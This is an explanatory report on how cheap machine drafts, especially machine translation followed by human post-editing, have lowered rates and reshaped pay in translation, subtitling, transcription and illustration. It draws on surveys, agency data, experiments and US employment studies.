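# How cheap automation resets pay in skilled professions even when output quality falls

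## What does it mean for a machine to reset the price of a skill?

Translators, transcribers and illustrators have long worked from scratch and charged by the word, the minute of audio or the image. Software can now produce a cheap first draft of much of this work. Many buyers now pay a person to correct that draft instead of ordering the whole job, usually at a lower price and sometimes even though the finished product is worse. If the lower price becomes the normal price in the trade, the machine has reset the price of the skill, even though people still do the work.

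Petr Čermoch translates television subtitles from English into Czech. Czech has a formal and an informal word for "you", so a subtitler has to judge how well two characters know each other and when in a series they would switch. He also has to write new jokes to replace English puns. Sarah O'Connor, who interviewed Čermoch for her book *We Are Not Machines*, reports his rates in the Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation*. One big agency, which sells translation to clients and buys it from freelancers, used to offer $5 per minute of video. It then started using a machine to translate the subtitles and sending the output to freelancers for correction, and cut the rate to $1.50. A freelancer would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same amount.

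Translators call this correction work post-editing, and this report also uses the term for correcting machine transcripts. Čermoch's figures are one freelancer's account of one agency, and a 70 percent drop may well be larger than most. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, told O'Connor that agencies in her field cut their per-word rates by about half.

### Four things that "pay" can mean

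It is clear what happened to Čermoch's rate but less clear what happened to his pay, because "pay" can refer to several quantities. The rate is the price per unit of work. Effective hourly pay is the rate multiplied by the units a worker completes in an hour. Yearly income also depends on how many paid hours the worker can find. The number of jobs in the whole trade is a separate quantity, and it can shrink while everyone who remains earns what they did before.

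A hypothetical market of 100 subtitlers illustrates the difference. In the starting year, each subtitler earns $5 per minute of video, finishes six minutes of video an hour and finds 1,000 hours of paid work. Each later row changes either the number of subtitlers, their rate, their speed or their hours, and leaves the other three unchanged.

| What happens | Rate per minute | Minutes done per hour | Effective hourly pay | Paid hours a year | Yearly income | Subtitlers with work |
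|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | $5.00 | 6 | $30 | 1,000 | $30,000 | 100 |
| The rate halves, speed doubles, and so does the amount of video | $2.50 | 12 | $30 | 1,000 | $30,000 | 100 |
| Harder programmes slow the work and everyone puts in longer hours | $5.00 | 5 | $25 | 1,200 | $30,000 | 100 |
| Buyers order a fifth less and spread the loss evenly | $5.00 | 6 | $30 | 800 | $24,000 | 100 |
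| Buyers order a fifth less and drop 20 people | $5.00 | 6 | $30 | 1,000 | $30,000 | 80 |

Demand falls by the same amount in the last two rows, but a researcher who looked only at incomes would find a crisis in one and no effect in the other.

Real statistics have gaps of this kind. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* puts the number of US jobs in 2025 at 73,900 and the self-employed share at 28 percent, but its median wage of $60,170 excludes the self-employed. The job total would therefore include an American freelancer in Čermoch's position, but the median wage would not. That wage is well above the bureau's median of $50,980 for all occupations, yet the Financial Times finds that typical translators' wages have dropped below the whole-economy average. Both can be true, since high earners can pull an average above the median.

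Hourly pay is the hardest of the four to observe, because freelancers spend unpaid time looking for work. In Mother Jones' *A Transcriptionist Reveals the Perils of the Gig Economy* (2019), a freelancer named Moore, who worked for the transcription company Rev, needed about 12 hours to get eight hours of work done. Finding the next job took ten minutes to half an hour. Dividing Moore's earnings by eight hours instead of 12 would overstate hourly pay by about half.

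Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. In *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that wages can fall while employment grows when a technology opens an expert skill to more people. A technology that takes over only the easier tasks can raise the wages of the specialists who remain.

### From a cheap draft to a normal price

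The claim that cheap automation lowers pay for good is really a chain of five claims:

1. A machine produces a cheap draft of the work.
2. Buyers redefine the job as correcting that draft.
3. Buyers cut the rate.
4. Experienced workers refuse the new job or leave the trade.
5. The new rate becomes normal.

Each step can happen without leading to the next. A cheap draft, for instance, doesn't change the rate by itself. Whether the rate falls depends largely on who runs the machine. A translator who runs it herself and still charges the from-scratch rate keeps the gain in speed, but an agency that runs it can claim that gain by paying her less. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) collected answers from 654 freelancers and 179 agencies, most of them small and European, and it records their opinions rather than their financial accounts. The freelancers reported that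 clients, predominantly agencies, had already machine-translated 24 percent of projects before sending them out, the same share as the year before. The share of freelancers who used machine translation on their own initiative rose from 58 to 69 percent.

The redefinition has gone further in China. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports figures from Peng Tianyang, who heads the graduate translation school at Beijing International Studies University. Chinese businesses handle about 40 percent of translation tasks as machine draft plus post-editing, and nearly 30 percent by technology alone. Post-editing may therefore be a stage on the way to no human work. O'Connor also hears that more companies are beginning to drop post-editing because the raw output satisfies them.

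Whether a buyer can go that far depends on the quality floor, the minimum standard that law, a contract or the buyer sets for the work. Peng, for example, remarks that no proper publishing house would print a raw machine translation. A streaming service that asks only for subtitles viewers can follow has a lower floor, and a company translating its internal emails may have none.

Agencies justify the lower rate by speed. They expect translators to work "at twice the pace for half the price", as O'Connor told Allen in *The real risk of AI*. Many translators dispute the premise. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told O'Connor that a thorough check means reading the source and the machine text side by side, which he finds two or three times harder than translating. In *What are we building?*, Flanagan (2026) quotes Čermoch, who compares the task to counting from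 one to a hundred while someone whispers random numbers in your ear. Such testimony is good evidence that the work is unpleasant, but weaker evidence of how long it takes, which determines whether hourly pay falls along with the rate.

Four Chinese translators give a similar account in 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on a business news site. Written translation at the upper end of the market used to pay 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters, and now commonly pays 150 to 200. From 2024 agencies lowered their prices in steps of 5 to 15 yuan, and many switched to having people correct machine drafts. AI was only part of the cause, because the pandemic had halved the income of one interviewee's company from 2020 onwards, and foreign firms were cutting back their business in China when AI translation arrived.

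Correction work is also spreading beyond translation. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, relays a Guardian report that job listings for cleaning up AI output have risen 87 percent, yet freelancers complain that clients lowball them.

The evidence that experienced people leave is weaker. Many told O'Connor that they refuse post-editing and that less skilled people replace them. A survey reported by ITI (2026), the British Institute of Translation and Interpreting, also found experienced translators less engaged with post-editing. Only a quarter of its respondents felt that their pay was fair for their experience, and 30 wrote that they were considering leaving, most often because of too little work and low rates. Among the European freelancers, 23 percent were considering giving up freelance work. But people who consider leaving may not leave, and the Chinese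 account describes almost the opposite pattern. Clients there choose translators with years of projects behind them, and beginners cannot get in. Beginners need experience to win work, but the cheap jobs that used to provide it now pay very little or have disappeared.

Buyers have to remember the new rate for it to become normal. Economists use the term "reference price" for the price a buyer considers usual and judges new offers against. A client who has bought subtitles at $1.50 a minute for three years may find $5 outrageous, though it was once the going rate. When pay stays low after the shock that lowered it has passed, economists call this wage hysteresis, a term from physics, where it describes iron that stays magnetic after the magnet is removed. A test for hysteresis in translation would have to check whether the rate recovered after the machine became more expensive or less useful,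 because a machine that is still cheap can keep the rate low without hysteresis.

### Who buys and who sells

Translation often has long supply chains. A drug company or film distributor rarely wants to find and manage freelancers in thirty languages, so it hires an agency, which may hire another agency, which hires the freelancer. Agencies in the European survey outsourced about 60 percent of their business. Freelancers got 42 percent of their work directly from clients, with no agency or platform in between, and the rest by subcontracting. Most sellers are small. Of the agencies surveyed, 88 percent had revenue below 5 million euros, while a few elsewhere in the industry approach a billion.

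This structure affects who can change a price. The freelancers told ELIS Research that agencies were much harder to negotiate with than direct clients. A majority found it virtually impossible to negotiate payment terms or general conditions with a large agency, although rates were somewhat easier. Agencies are also under pressure, since their clients send them less work or demand lower rates for post-editing. Freelancers can look for direct clients instead, and CIOL's *The landscape for linguists in 2026* (2026) lists this among the adaptations from the survey's next edition. However, participants in earlier editions planned the same shift two years running, and it did not happen.

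Translation also has few formal barriers to entry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that translators in the United States typically need no general certification, though most states require it of court interpreters. If an experienced translator turns down a post-editing job, licensing rules usually don't prevent the agency from hiring someone cheaper.

In transcription, online platforms do much of what agencies do in translation. A customer uploads a recording and pays by the minute, and freelancers pick jobs from a common pool at a rate the platform sets, with little room to negotiate. Moore also earned money at Rev by grading other people's transcripts, but by Moore's account those earnings fell by at least a quarter when the company changed how grading worked. Court reporters, who make word-for-word records of trials, are a better-paid branch of the trade, with US median pay of $72,420.

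Illustrators mostly deal directly with clients such as publishers, magazines and game studios. The fee usually buys the right to use an image in agreed ways, so the same drawing can cost more on a book cover than inside the book. Some illustrators have an agent, who negotiates for a commission, and smaller buyers often use freelance marketplaces such as Fiverr or Upwork. No large intermediary can move the whole field to correcting machine output at once, so the change would probably come one job at a time. An illustrator might lose work without anyone offering a lower rate. O'Connor sees the most danger in the middle of the production process, in jobs like advertising storyboards, where the audience never sees the drawing and the employer wants it fast.

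### The tools, in order of arrival

PLAI's *Could ChatGPT Reproduce a Proustian Masterpiece Worth Reading?* traces the hope of automating translation to the postwar years, when IBM and the US authorities wanted a machine that could translate Russian. Translation memory, a more modest tool, came next. It stores finished translations and suggests them when a similar sentence appears, which suits financial statements and instruction manuals. Although the stored translations are human work, the software already gave agencies a reason to pay less for repeated text.

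Google Translate launched in 2006. It was free, but its output was often clumsy. Even so, the Financial Times shows that growth in the number of American interpreters and translators became very slow around 2010, when their pay also began to fall relative to the average. In 2016 Google moved to neural translation, which uses a network trained on millions of translated sentences to translate each sentence as a whole, and the results became much more fluent. Similar methods improved speech recognition over the same decade, and transcription companies began to sell machine transcripts alongside human ones.

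Post-editing was already used in prestige television before ChatGPT existed. When *Squid Game* became a worldwide success in 2021, the Spanish subtitlers' association ATRAE protested that the show's subtitles were post-edited machine translation and urged the big platforms to give up the practice.

The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public in 2022, and ChatGPT followed in November. The image generators were the first machines that could draft illustrators' work, whereas translators had already had free machine translation for sixteen years. Language models changed translators' work further. Respondents to the European survey use them mostly to replace older machine translation or to edit and check translations, a task that agencies had left to people.

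## How is the pay for correcting a machine translation set?

Agencies pay for post-editing mainly by the word, by the hour, or by how much of the draft the translator changes. The method affects the total pay and determines who loses money when the machine produces a bad draft.

### Three ways to pay for the same job

Under per-word pay for machine translation post-editing (MTPE), the agency multiplies the number of words in the source text by a discounted version of the translator's rate for translating from scratch. Sakamoto and Bawa Mason (2024), in *In search of a fair MTPE pricing model*, found this method more often than any other in the literature they reviewed, with a typical discount of 25 to 40 percent. Both sides know the total before the work begins. However, agencies can set the discount without looking at the draft, and if the draft turns out to be bad, the translator spends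 longer on it for the same money. Palmer (2026), in *Beyond words*, writes that the translator can then either put in the extra time at a loss or let the quality slip.

Under hourly pay, the translator reports the hours or a program records them, and the agency pays an hourly rate for them. A bad draft costs the buyer more, while the translator's hourly earnings stay the same. But the buyer doesn't know the price in advance, and a fast translator earns less for a text than a slow one unless she charges more per hour.

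When pay depends on how much the translator changes, agencies can calculate it only after the text is finished. Software compares the machine's draft with the corrected version and counts the smallest number of edits that would turn one into the other. That number, as a percentage of the text's length, is the edit distance. The agency pays more when the percentage is higher, so the translator and the agency share the risk of a bad draft. The measure misses work that doesn't change the text. A translator might spend ten minutes researching a term and find that the machine translated it correctly, which adds nothing to the edit distance. According to Palmer, some agencies pay only for the segments (usually sentences) that the translator edited.

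The percentage also depends on who does the editing. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares two groups who corrected machine translations of specialised abstracts. People from the translation field, including students and teachers, made edits amounting to about 8 percent of the text. The figure for experts in language technology was more than 10 percentage points higher, perhaps because translators are used to guidelines on what to leave alone. An agency that paid strictly in proportion to edits would have paid the technology experts more than twice as much.

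The same job can earn very different sums under the three methods. Girletti and Lefer (2024), in *Introducing MTPE Pricing in Translator Training*, describe a classroom exercise in which 20 master's students in Belgium corrected the same machine translation, a 196-word description of an indoor garden kit. Software recorded their times and edits, which gave these payments:

| Method | Rate | Lowest pay | Average pay | Highest pay |
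|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the word | €0.08 a word | €15.68 | €15.68 | €15.68 |
| By the minute | €0.50 a minute | €2.00 | €8.63 | €32.50 |
| By amount changed | €0.01 to €0.10 a word, rising with the edits | €7.84 | €8.62 | €15.68 |

The spread in pay by the minute is probably exaggerated. The software didn't count time spent reading sentences that a student left unchanged, and the slowest students may have left the window open. In the last row, the instructors paid €0.04 a word for changes of up to 25 percent and €0.08 above that, so a student near the boundary could double her pay by rewriting a few more phrases.

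Much of the gap between the methods also comes from the rates the instructors picked. To set the word rate, they started from €0.10, the rate for translating from scratch, and took off only 20 percent. At €0.05 a word, closer to what Belgian agencies pay for post-editing, the job would have paid €9.80, close to the averages for the other two methods.

The students changed their minds after seeing the sums. Beforehand, nine of 20 thought hourly pay was the fairest method and only four chose per-word pay. Afterwards, ten of 15 wanted per-word pay and nobody wanted pay based on how much the translator changed.

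### Discounts for repeated text

Agencies often take a further discount for text that resembles earlier work. This practice began with translation memory, software that stores past translations and can measure how much of a new text matches them. The agency pays the full rate for new sentences, less for a "fuzzy match" with a similar stored sentence, and least for an exact match. *Rethinking payments*, an article from the American Translators Association, recounts how some people in the trade applied the idea to machine drafts by assuming that a draft was worth as much as a memory match of a certain percentage.

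However, a machine draft is less useful than a memory match. A person has usually translated the stored sentence and someone has approved it, while a machine may translate the same term differently from one sentence to the next. An agency manager told Sakamoto and Bawa Mason that translators put in far more effort when they have to make an inconsistent draft consistent.

Many agencies apply a translation-memory discount on top of the discount for post-editing. In *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed freelancers in Belgium between June and August 2024 and received 176 valid responses. The freelancers reported memory discounts in 72 percent of their agency arrangements for translation and 80 percent of those for post-editing. Some said that agencies expected them to correct certain segments for free.

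Suppose an agency pays €0.05 a word for post-editing a 1,000-word text. It pays half that rate for 200 words that the translation memory identifies as fuzzy matches, and a fifth of it for another 200 that are exact matches. The translator earns €30 for the 600 new words, €5 for the fuzzy matches and €2 for the exact matches. The total of €37 is 59 percent less than the €90 the translator would earn for translating the text from scratch at €0.09 a word with no memory discount.

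But if the agency applied the same memory discounts to the from-scratch job, it would pay only €66.60, and the gap would shrink to 44 percent. The double discount therefore makes the most difference to translators whose alternative is work without a memory discount. Such work usually comes from direct clients, who took these discounts in only 23 percent of cases.

### How much faster does the translator have to work?

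A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean lower hourly pay, because the machine draft may let the translator finish more words. Say that she earns *r* per word and translates *v* words an hour from scratch, so that her hourly pay is *r* × *v*. The agency then takes off a discount *d*, and the draft makes her *g* times as fast. She now earns *r* × (1 − *d*) per word and completes *g* × *v* words an hour. Her hourly pay becomes:

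*r* × *v* × (1 − *d*) × *g*

Her new hourly pay is her old hourly pay multiplied by (1 − *d*) × *g*. She breaks even when the speed-up, *g*, equals 1/(1 − *d*). If an agency halves the rate, for example, she has to work twice as fast to earn the same per hour.

The discount is fair to the translator if it equals the share of her time that the machine draft saves. Working 40 percent faster saves only 29 percent of her time, so an agency that measured a 40 percent gain in speed and cut her rate by 40 percent would lower her hourly pay by 16 percent.

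The table shows the average rate per word that agencies paid for several language pairs in the Belgian survey, with the number of respondents in brackets. It also includes the subtitle rates that Petr Čermoch described to the Financial Times.

| Work | From-scratch rate | Post-editing rate | Discount | Break-even speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch to French | €0.10 (25) | €0.06 (10) | 40% | 1.7 |
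| English to French | €0.09 (12) | €0.05 (12) | 44% | 1.8 |
| English to Dutch | €0.09 (8) | €0.05 (5) | 44% | 1.8 |
| French to Dutch | €0.09 (12) | €0.05 (5) | 44% | 1.8 |
| English to Czech subtitles, per minute of video | $5.00 (1) | $1.50 (1) | 70% | 3.3 |

These samples are very small. The Belgian rates are only a few cents and their averages are rounded to the nearest cent, so the unrounded figures for English to French could give a break-even speed-up between about 1.5 and 2.1. The people who reported translation rates may also differ from those who reported post-editing rates, so the discount may not be one that any individual faced. The larger pooled sample, with 90 translation rates and 40 post-editing rates across all languages, gives a similar result. Based on that sample, *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) reports that Belgian agencies pay about 40 percent less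 for post-editing.

Over the same period, the rate for translating from scratch hardly changed. Girletti and Lefer compare their figures with a 2018 survey by the Belgian translators' association and find that agencies paid around €0.10 a word in both years, although inflation had reduced the value of that sum. An agency can therefore pay less for a text by ordering it as post-editing, without changing its translation rate.

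A speed-up of 3.3 would be hard to reach for Čermoch's subtitles. A subtitler who completes six minutes of video an hour from scratch would have to complete 20 at the new rate. Watching those 20 minutes once would take a third of the hour, leaving 40 minutes for all the corrections.

### How much faster do translators work in practice?

The largest body of evidence comes from the records of one agency, TranslateMedia. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed 90 million words that 879 freelancers translated or post-edited in 11 language pairs between January 2019 and June 2021. On average, post-editing produced 66 percent more words an hour than translation. That speed-up almost exactly offsets a 40 percent discount, so on these averages the typical Belgian discount would leave hourly pay about the same.

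But the results varied widely by language. From English to French, post-editors were 2.3 times as fast, well above the 1.8 times needed to maintain hourly pay at the Belgian rates, so their hourly pay would rise by 28 percent. From English to Swedish, they were 7 percent slower, and the same rates would cut their hourly pay almost in half.

The average of 66 percent may overstate how much post-editing speeds up translators. TranslateMedia tended to choose well-structured and repetitive texts for post-editing, and such texts are quicker to translate anyway. A second freelancer revised every text, and revisers were 38 percent faster on post-edited texts than on human translations, even though the standards were the same. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been better or simpler, or that revisers were less careful with them. If simpler texts explained the whole difference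 in revision speed, and sped up translators equally, machine translation itself would make translators only about 20 percent faster. A discount of more than 17 percent would then lower their hourly pay.

The timing software also removed any pause of more than two minutes, so longer research wasn't counted. A few very fast jobs raised some of the averages. From English to Polish, post-editing looked 18 percent faster across all jobs, but it was 4 percent slower in the 89 percent of jobs that remained after Terribile removed the outliers.

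Controlled experiments have found a similar range. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) covers translators of banking and finance texts, who already had a translation memory. When they also had machine drafts, they worked 60 percent faster from German to French but only 9 percent faster from German to Italian.

Language models have improved the drafts since then, even for fiction. In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) asked four professional literary translators to work on an Italian translation of excerpts from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. Each translated one part from scratch and corrected drafts of the other parts by three models. Translating from scratch took 116 minutes in total. Correcting took 64 minutes for GPT-4's drafts, 87 for those of a small model the researchers had trained on novels, and 120 for those of the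 older GPT-3.5.

The next table applies a 40 percent discount to each of these results. A figure of 100 means the translator earns as much per hour as when translating from scratch.

| Evidence | Work | Speed-up | Hourly pay after a 40% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terribile | All 11 language pairs | 1.66 | 100 |
| | English to French | 2.30 | 138 |
| | English to Swedish | 0.93 | 56 |
| *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* | German to French, finance | 1.60 | 96 |
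| | German to Italian, finance | 1.09 | 66 |
| Castaldo and colleagues | English to Italian novel, GPT-4 draft | 1.80 | 108 |
| | The same novel, small adapted model | 1.33 | 80 |
| | The same novel, GPT-3.5 draft | 0.97 | 58 |

None of these speed-ups comes near the 3.3 times that post-editors would need to keep their hourly pay at the subtitle rate, although none was measured on subtitles. At a 70 percent discount, even the English to French post-editors would lose 31 percent of their hourly pay.

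The novel experiment also shows how pay based on the amount changed can fail to reflect the time a correction takes. The GPT-3.5 draft needed slightly fewer edits than the GPT-4 draft but took almost twice as long to correct. An agency that paid by edits would have paid a little less for the slower job. Terribile likewise found no strong correlation between edit distance and speed in the agency's records, and concluded that edits are a poor proxy for productivity.

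GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well produce drafts that need less correction. How much that would speed up the work is uncertain, because someone still has to check a good draft. In a 2021 experiment, 30 English to Czech professionals worked on the output of 13 translation engines. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes the link the experiment found between quality and speed as much more complicated than earlier work had suggested.

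The translator's experience may matter too. *Time on task*, part of a 2026 book, found no significant gain in speed when novice translators worked from machine drafts, though the sample was too small to generalise from.

Agencies could also try to speed up the checking by pointing translators to likely errors. *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight professional English-to-Dutch translators. They corrected some drafts unaided, some with suspected errors highlighted, and some with suggested corrections as well. Their average speed was about the same in every condition, although six of the eight believed the suggestions had made them faster. Translators' impressions of their own speed are therefore a weak basis for setting a discount, and an agency's impressions presumably are too.

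The researchers had also planted serious errors in the texts, such as a missing negation. The professionals fixed only 62.5 percent of them unaided, but about 90 percent when the errors were highlighted. Translators in other experiments may likewise have gained some of their speed by missing errors, and a translator who checks more thoroughly would find it harder to break even.

### Why agencies pay by the word

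The agencies' case for a discount has some force, because a machine draft saves time on average and a buyer who supplies the draft has a reasonable claim to part of the saving. Sakamoto and Bawa Mason heard the case in more detail in September 2022, when they held a 90-minute online discussion with senior managers from eight agencies, mostly small or medium-sized. A British trade association, for which Bawa Mason works part-time, had selected the agencies. Six had answered a questionnaire beforehand. All six paid for post-editing by the word, and some also paid by the hour or by edit distance for certain work.

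The managers objected to hourly pay mainly because clients want to know the cost before they order, especially when translation is a minor part of a larger budget. A word rate gives clients a firm figure. The managers agreed that the discount should reflect the translator's effort, but they found that effort hard to predict because it depends on the quality of the machine's draft.

The managers were even less happy with edit distance. One pointed out that it counts keystrokes but not the time a translator spends thinking about a sentence. Another worried that dishonest translators would over-edit to raise their pay. A third had to delay paying freelancers because the agency couldn't work out what it owed them until its client had calculated the bill. Three of the four agencies that used edit distance did so only with clients and paid their translators another way. Two of these three accepted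 that they might lose money on such jobs, so the translator doesn't always bear all the risk.

One manager argued that better drafts had made post-editing easier to sell to translators, since those who get through a large volume can earn more than they would translating from scratch. The English-to-French speed-up suggests this is true of some work. But their pay then depends heavily on speed. The managers described large competitors whose online platforms continuously monitor how fast translators work. One manager found this "scary", while another thought translators would accept it for 25 percent more pay. Another concern was that translators who earn more by working faster stop researching unfamiliar terms.

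Two managers also said that combining machine drafts with translation memory was more profitable than using translation memory alone, so their agencies, at least, probably kept some of the saving.

Some companies measure the effort before they set a rate. Girletti and Lefer describe how the agency Acolad tests a translation engine with two linguists, one of whom may be much faster than the other, and applies the resulting discount to every later job with the same engine and language pair. They also describe a simpler proposal from the blog of the language company RWS. The translator post-edits for one hour, then divides her usual hourly rate by the number of words she finished to get a per-word rate for the rest of the project. If she charges €35 an hour and corrects 700 words, that rate is €0.05. The client gets a fixed price early on, and the translator's pay no longer depends on an agency's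 guess about her speed, provided that the first hour is typical of the rest.

Hourly pay for post-editing seems to be rare in Belgium. When Girletti and Lefer asked freelancers there for the best way to price post-editing, 59 of 81 chose hourly pay and 17 chose a word rate. Of the 79 agency arrangements respondents described, 63 paid by the source word and only nine by the hour. Among the 52 people who post-edited for agencies and answered the question, 21 percent were satisfied with their income from it. The figure was 33 percent for agency translation and 67 percent for translation for direct clients.

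The level of pay seems to explain more of this dissatisfaction than the pricing method does. About half of the respondents who rated word-based pricing for post-editing were satisfied with it as a method. Belgian agencies that paid by the hour offered an average of €33 an hour for post-editing, though that figure is based on only seven respondents. At the average word rate of €0.06, a post-editor would earn the same by correcting about 550 words an hour. That is close to the bottom of the typical range of 530 to 1,440 that Terribile recorded, so switching to hourly pay at that level might not raise a translator's earnings on many jobs.

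The Swiss half of the survey, with 194 valid responses, supports the same conclusion. Girletti and Lefer found that Swiss freelancers sold most of their post-editing to direct clients and usually charged by the hour. They asked for an average of 94 francs an hour (25 respondents), slightly more than the 90 francs they charged for revising human translations. These freelancers had more experience than the Belgians and live in a more expensive country, and the sample would not include people who had already left the trade. But Swiss agencies that paid by the hour offered only about 50 francs for post-editing, according to the six freelancers who reported a figure.

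## How far have translators' incomes fallen, and did machines cause it?

The official American series on translators' pay covers only employees, and the European evidence comes mainly from surveys of rates and workload. Most of these sources suggest that incomes have fallen. To find out whether machines caused the fall, researchers have to compare translators who faced more machine competition with those who faced less.

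### What translators report

In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2024* (2024), 919 freelancers and 257 language companies described their business in 2023. For the first time since the survey began in 2013, a majority in each group reported lower prices and less work. Freelancers and small companies did markedly worse than the rest.

The freelancers complained that post-editing was replacing better-paid translation. Generative AI can't have caused much of this directly, since ELIS Research described its use in the industry as still in its infancy. But the use of machine translation in general kept rising. That year, a Hollywood strike also badly hurt subtitling and dubbing, which earlier editions had identified as a growth area, and some countries' poor results coincided with local economic downturns.

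Girletti and Lefer report that in the 2025 edition, only 57 percent of freelancers said they earned enough from freelancing. Half of the companies said AI was directly hurting their business, because clients outsourced less or pushed down post-editing rates. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, 43 percent of the translators said generative AI had reduced their income.

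In late 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association for translators for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026). Many said they had lost work or had clients who insisted on AI tools. More agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translating towards post-editing.

A 2024 survey by the European Language Council, a network of universities and language organisations, had more positive results. About 70 percent of its 600 respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same, while 35.5 percent reported less work. Freelancers made up 83 percent of the respondents.

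Part of this conflict may come from what translators count as their rate. Suppose a translator always charges €0.09 a word for translation and €0.05 for post-editing. If post-editing grows from none of her work to half of it, her average price per word falls 22 percent, to €0.07. She could truthfully tell one survey that her rates are stable and another that her prices have fallen. The European Language Industry Survey can't separate lower rates from a shift to post-editing because, as Girletti and Lefer point out, it doesn't distinguish between translation, revision and post-editing.

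The two surveys may also have reached different parts of a market that is splitting. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes some polarisation, with the cheaper end of the translation market under threat while technology-related jobs in the language industry look quite healthy.

### How far to trust the surveys

The European Language Council's survey looks less favorable once inflation is counted, because its 70 percent includes everyone whose rate stayed the same. If consumer prices rise by 20 percent, a translator whose rate doesn't change can buy 17 percent less with what she earns per word. Belgian agencies, for example, paid about the same for translation from scratch in 2024 as in 2018. Inflation also increased the loss for freelancers who told ELIS Research that their prices had fallen.

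Self-selection could bias the results in either direction. Translators who have lost work have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about AI, and more time to do it. The Quebec survey took 37 minutes on average, and of about 2,750 translators invited, 499 started it and 175 finished. But those who did worst may have already left the trade, and a survey of the remaining translators would then understate the losses.

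Professional associations' surveys probably overstate translators' rates. Girletti and Lefer's review of such surveys found that members tend to charge more than non-members or to be more satisfied with their jobs. Of the Quebec respondents, 92 percent were certified translators and almost half had more than 20 years of experience. The Society of Authors' members include many book translators, whose contracts differ from those of people who translate manuals for agencies. The society's survey also asked respondents what caused their loss, but translators often don't know why a client has stopped calling.

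The European Language Industry Survey is open to non-members, but it is anonymous, so ELIS Research can't follow the same people from one year to the next. A change in the results may therefore reflect a change in who answered. In 2025, 40 percent of the freelancers who responded lived in France, Italy or Hungary. The 2024 edition had 140 freelancers from Italy and one from Switzerland.

The size of the fall is even less certain than its direction. A majority that reports lower prices may have lost 2 percent or 40 percent. The individual accounts that give amounts come from very few people. The four Chinese translators in the article on Huxiu (虎嗅网) described some of the steepest drops at the bottom of the market. A beginner could charge 80–120 yuan per thousand characters in 2019, but offers of 30–40 yuan are now common. The four translators' own incomes changed in different ways. Anna owns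 the company whose income halved in the pandemic. It now specialises in medical translation and interpreting, and its yearly income has risen from a low of 300,000–400,000 yuan to 600,000–700,000 since 2023. Pan Ting, who translates patents on the side, earned the most from this work in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT came out.

### The American figures

US employment data don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey about AI. The Financial Times calculates that translators' share of all US employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak, and that most of the decline is recent, as their number has fallen markedly over the past five years. Their typical pay has slipped relative to the average since about 2010 and is now consistently below it for the first time.

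The fall in relative pay may mean only that translators' wages grew more slowly than other people's, not that translators earn fewer dollars than before. The figures also leave out freelancers, who have no long-term contract to protect them and may have lost more. The only hint about freelancers' incomes is that the number of new translation projects on the big online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to an Oxford index that the Financial Times cites.

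Growth in the number of translators slowed at about the time Google Translate became widely used, so machine translation may have contributed. But a national trend can't separate its effect from those of the many other changes around 2010, in the aftermath of a financial crisis.

### A comparison of 695 local labour markets

The Oxford economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States. Google released Translate as an app in 2010, and people took it up faster in some areas than in others. The researchers measured this uptake by local Google search interest in Google Translate. Translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more.

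That correlation alone could be misleading. A city with many immigrants may have more work for interpreters and also more people who look up Google Translate. Translators may leave another city for unrelated reasons, and residents may then use free software because they can't find anyone to hire.

To deal with this problem, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, which is something that made people in certain places use the app more but had no other connection with translators' jobs. Suppose, for example, that a phone company had installed the app on all its handsets in some cities and not in others, by chance. Translators in the two groups of cities would otherwise have had similar prospects, so if employment then grew more slowly in the cities with the app, the app would be the likely reason. The researcher considers only the differences in app use that the instrument explains.

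The method fails if the instrument affects translators in some other way, and statistical tests can't fully rule that out. The instrumental variable result supported the simpler comparison. The researchers also ran placebo tests, which repeat an analysis where the supposed cause should make no difference. Finding an effect there would mean the method is flawed.

Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the study, reports that each 1 percent increase in the use of machine translation lowered the growth of translator employment by about 0.7 percentage points. In an essay about the research, Frey estimates that roughly 28,000 more translator jobs would have emerged between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Adding those to the 73,900 jobs that existed in 2025 would make the occupation more than a third larger.

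The estimated 28,000 jobs are ones that were never created, not layoffs. A translator with a steady job might not have noticed anything, while a graduate would have found fewer openings. In areas that used machine translation heavily, demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German also grew more slowly in job ads from employers outside the profession.

The result for wages is much less dramatic. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short news report on the study, says that translators' wages dipped after Google Translate appeared but later recovered, as translators moved to complex tasks that the software couldn't handle. This is hard to reconcile with the long relative decline in the Financial Times figures, unless translators' wages recovered in dollars while wages in other occupations rose faster. The average wage can also recover without anyone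 getting a raise, if the people who do simple, badly paid translation leave the occupation.

Searches are a crude measure of how businesses buy translation. In wxrks' *Is Google Translate replacing translators?*, a translation vendor argues that ordinary people use Google Translate to read web pages, while most paid work comes from large companies with long-term contracts. A client in Denver may also hire an agency in Seattle, which the local comparison would miss. But random errors in a measure usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so they wouldn't explain why the researchers found one.

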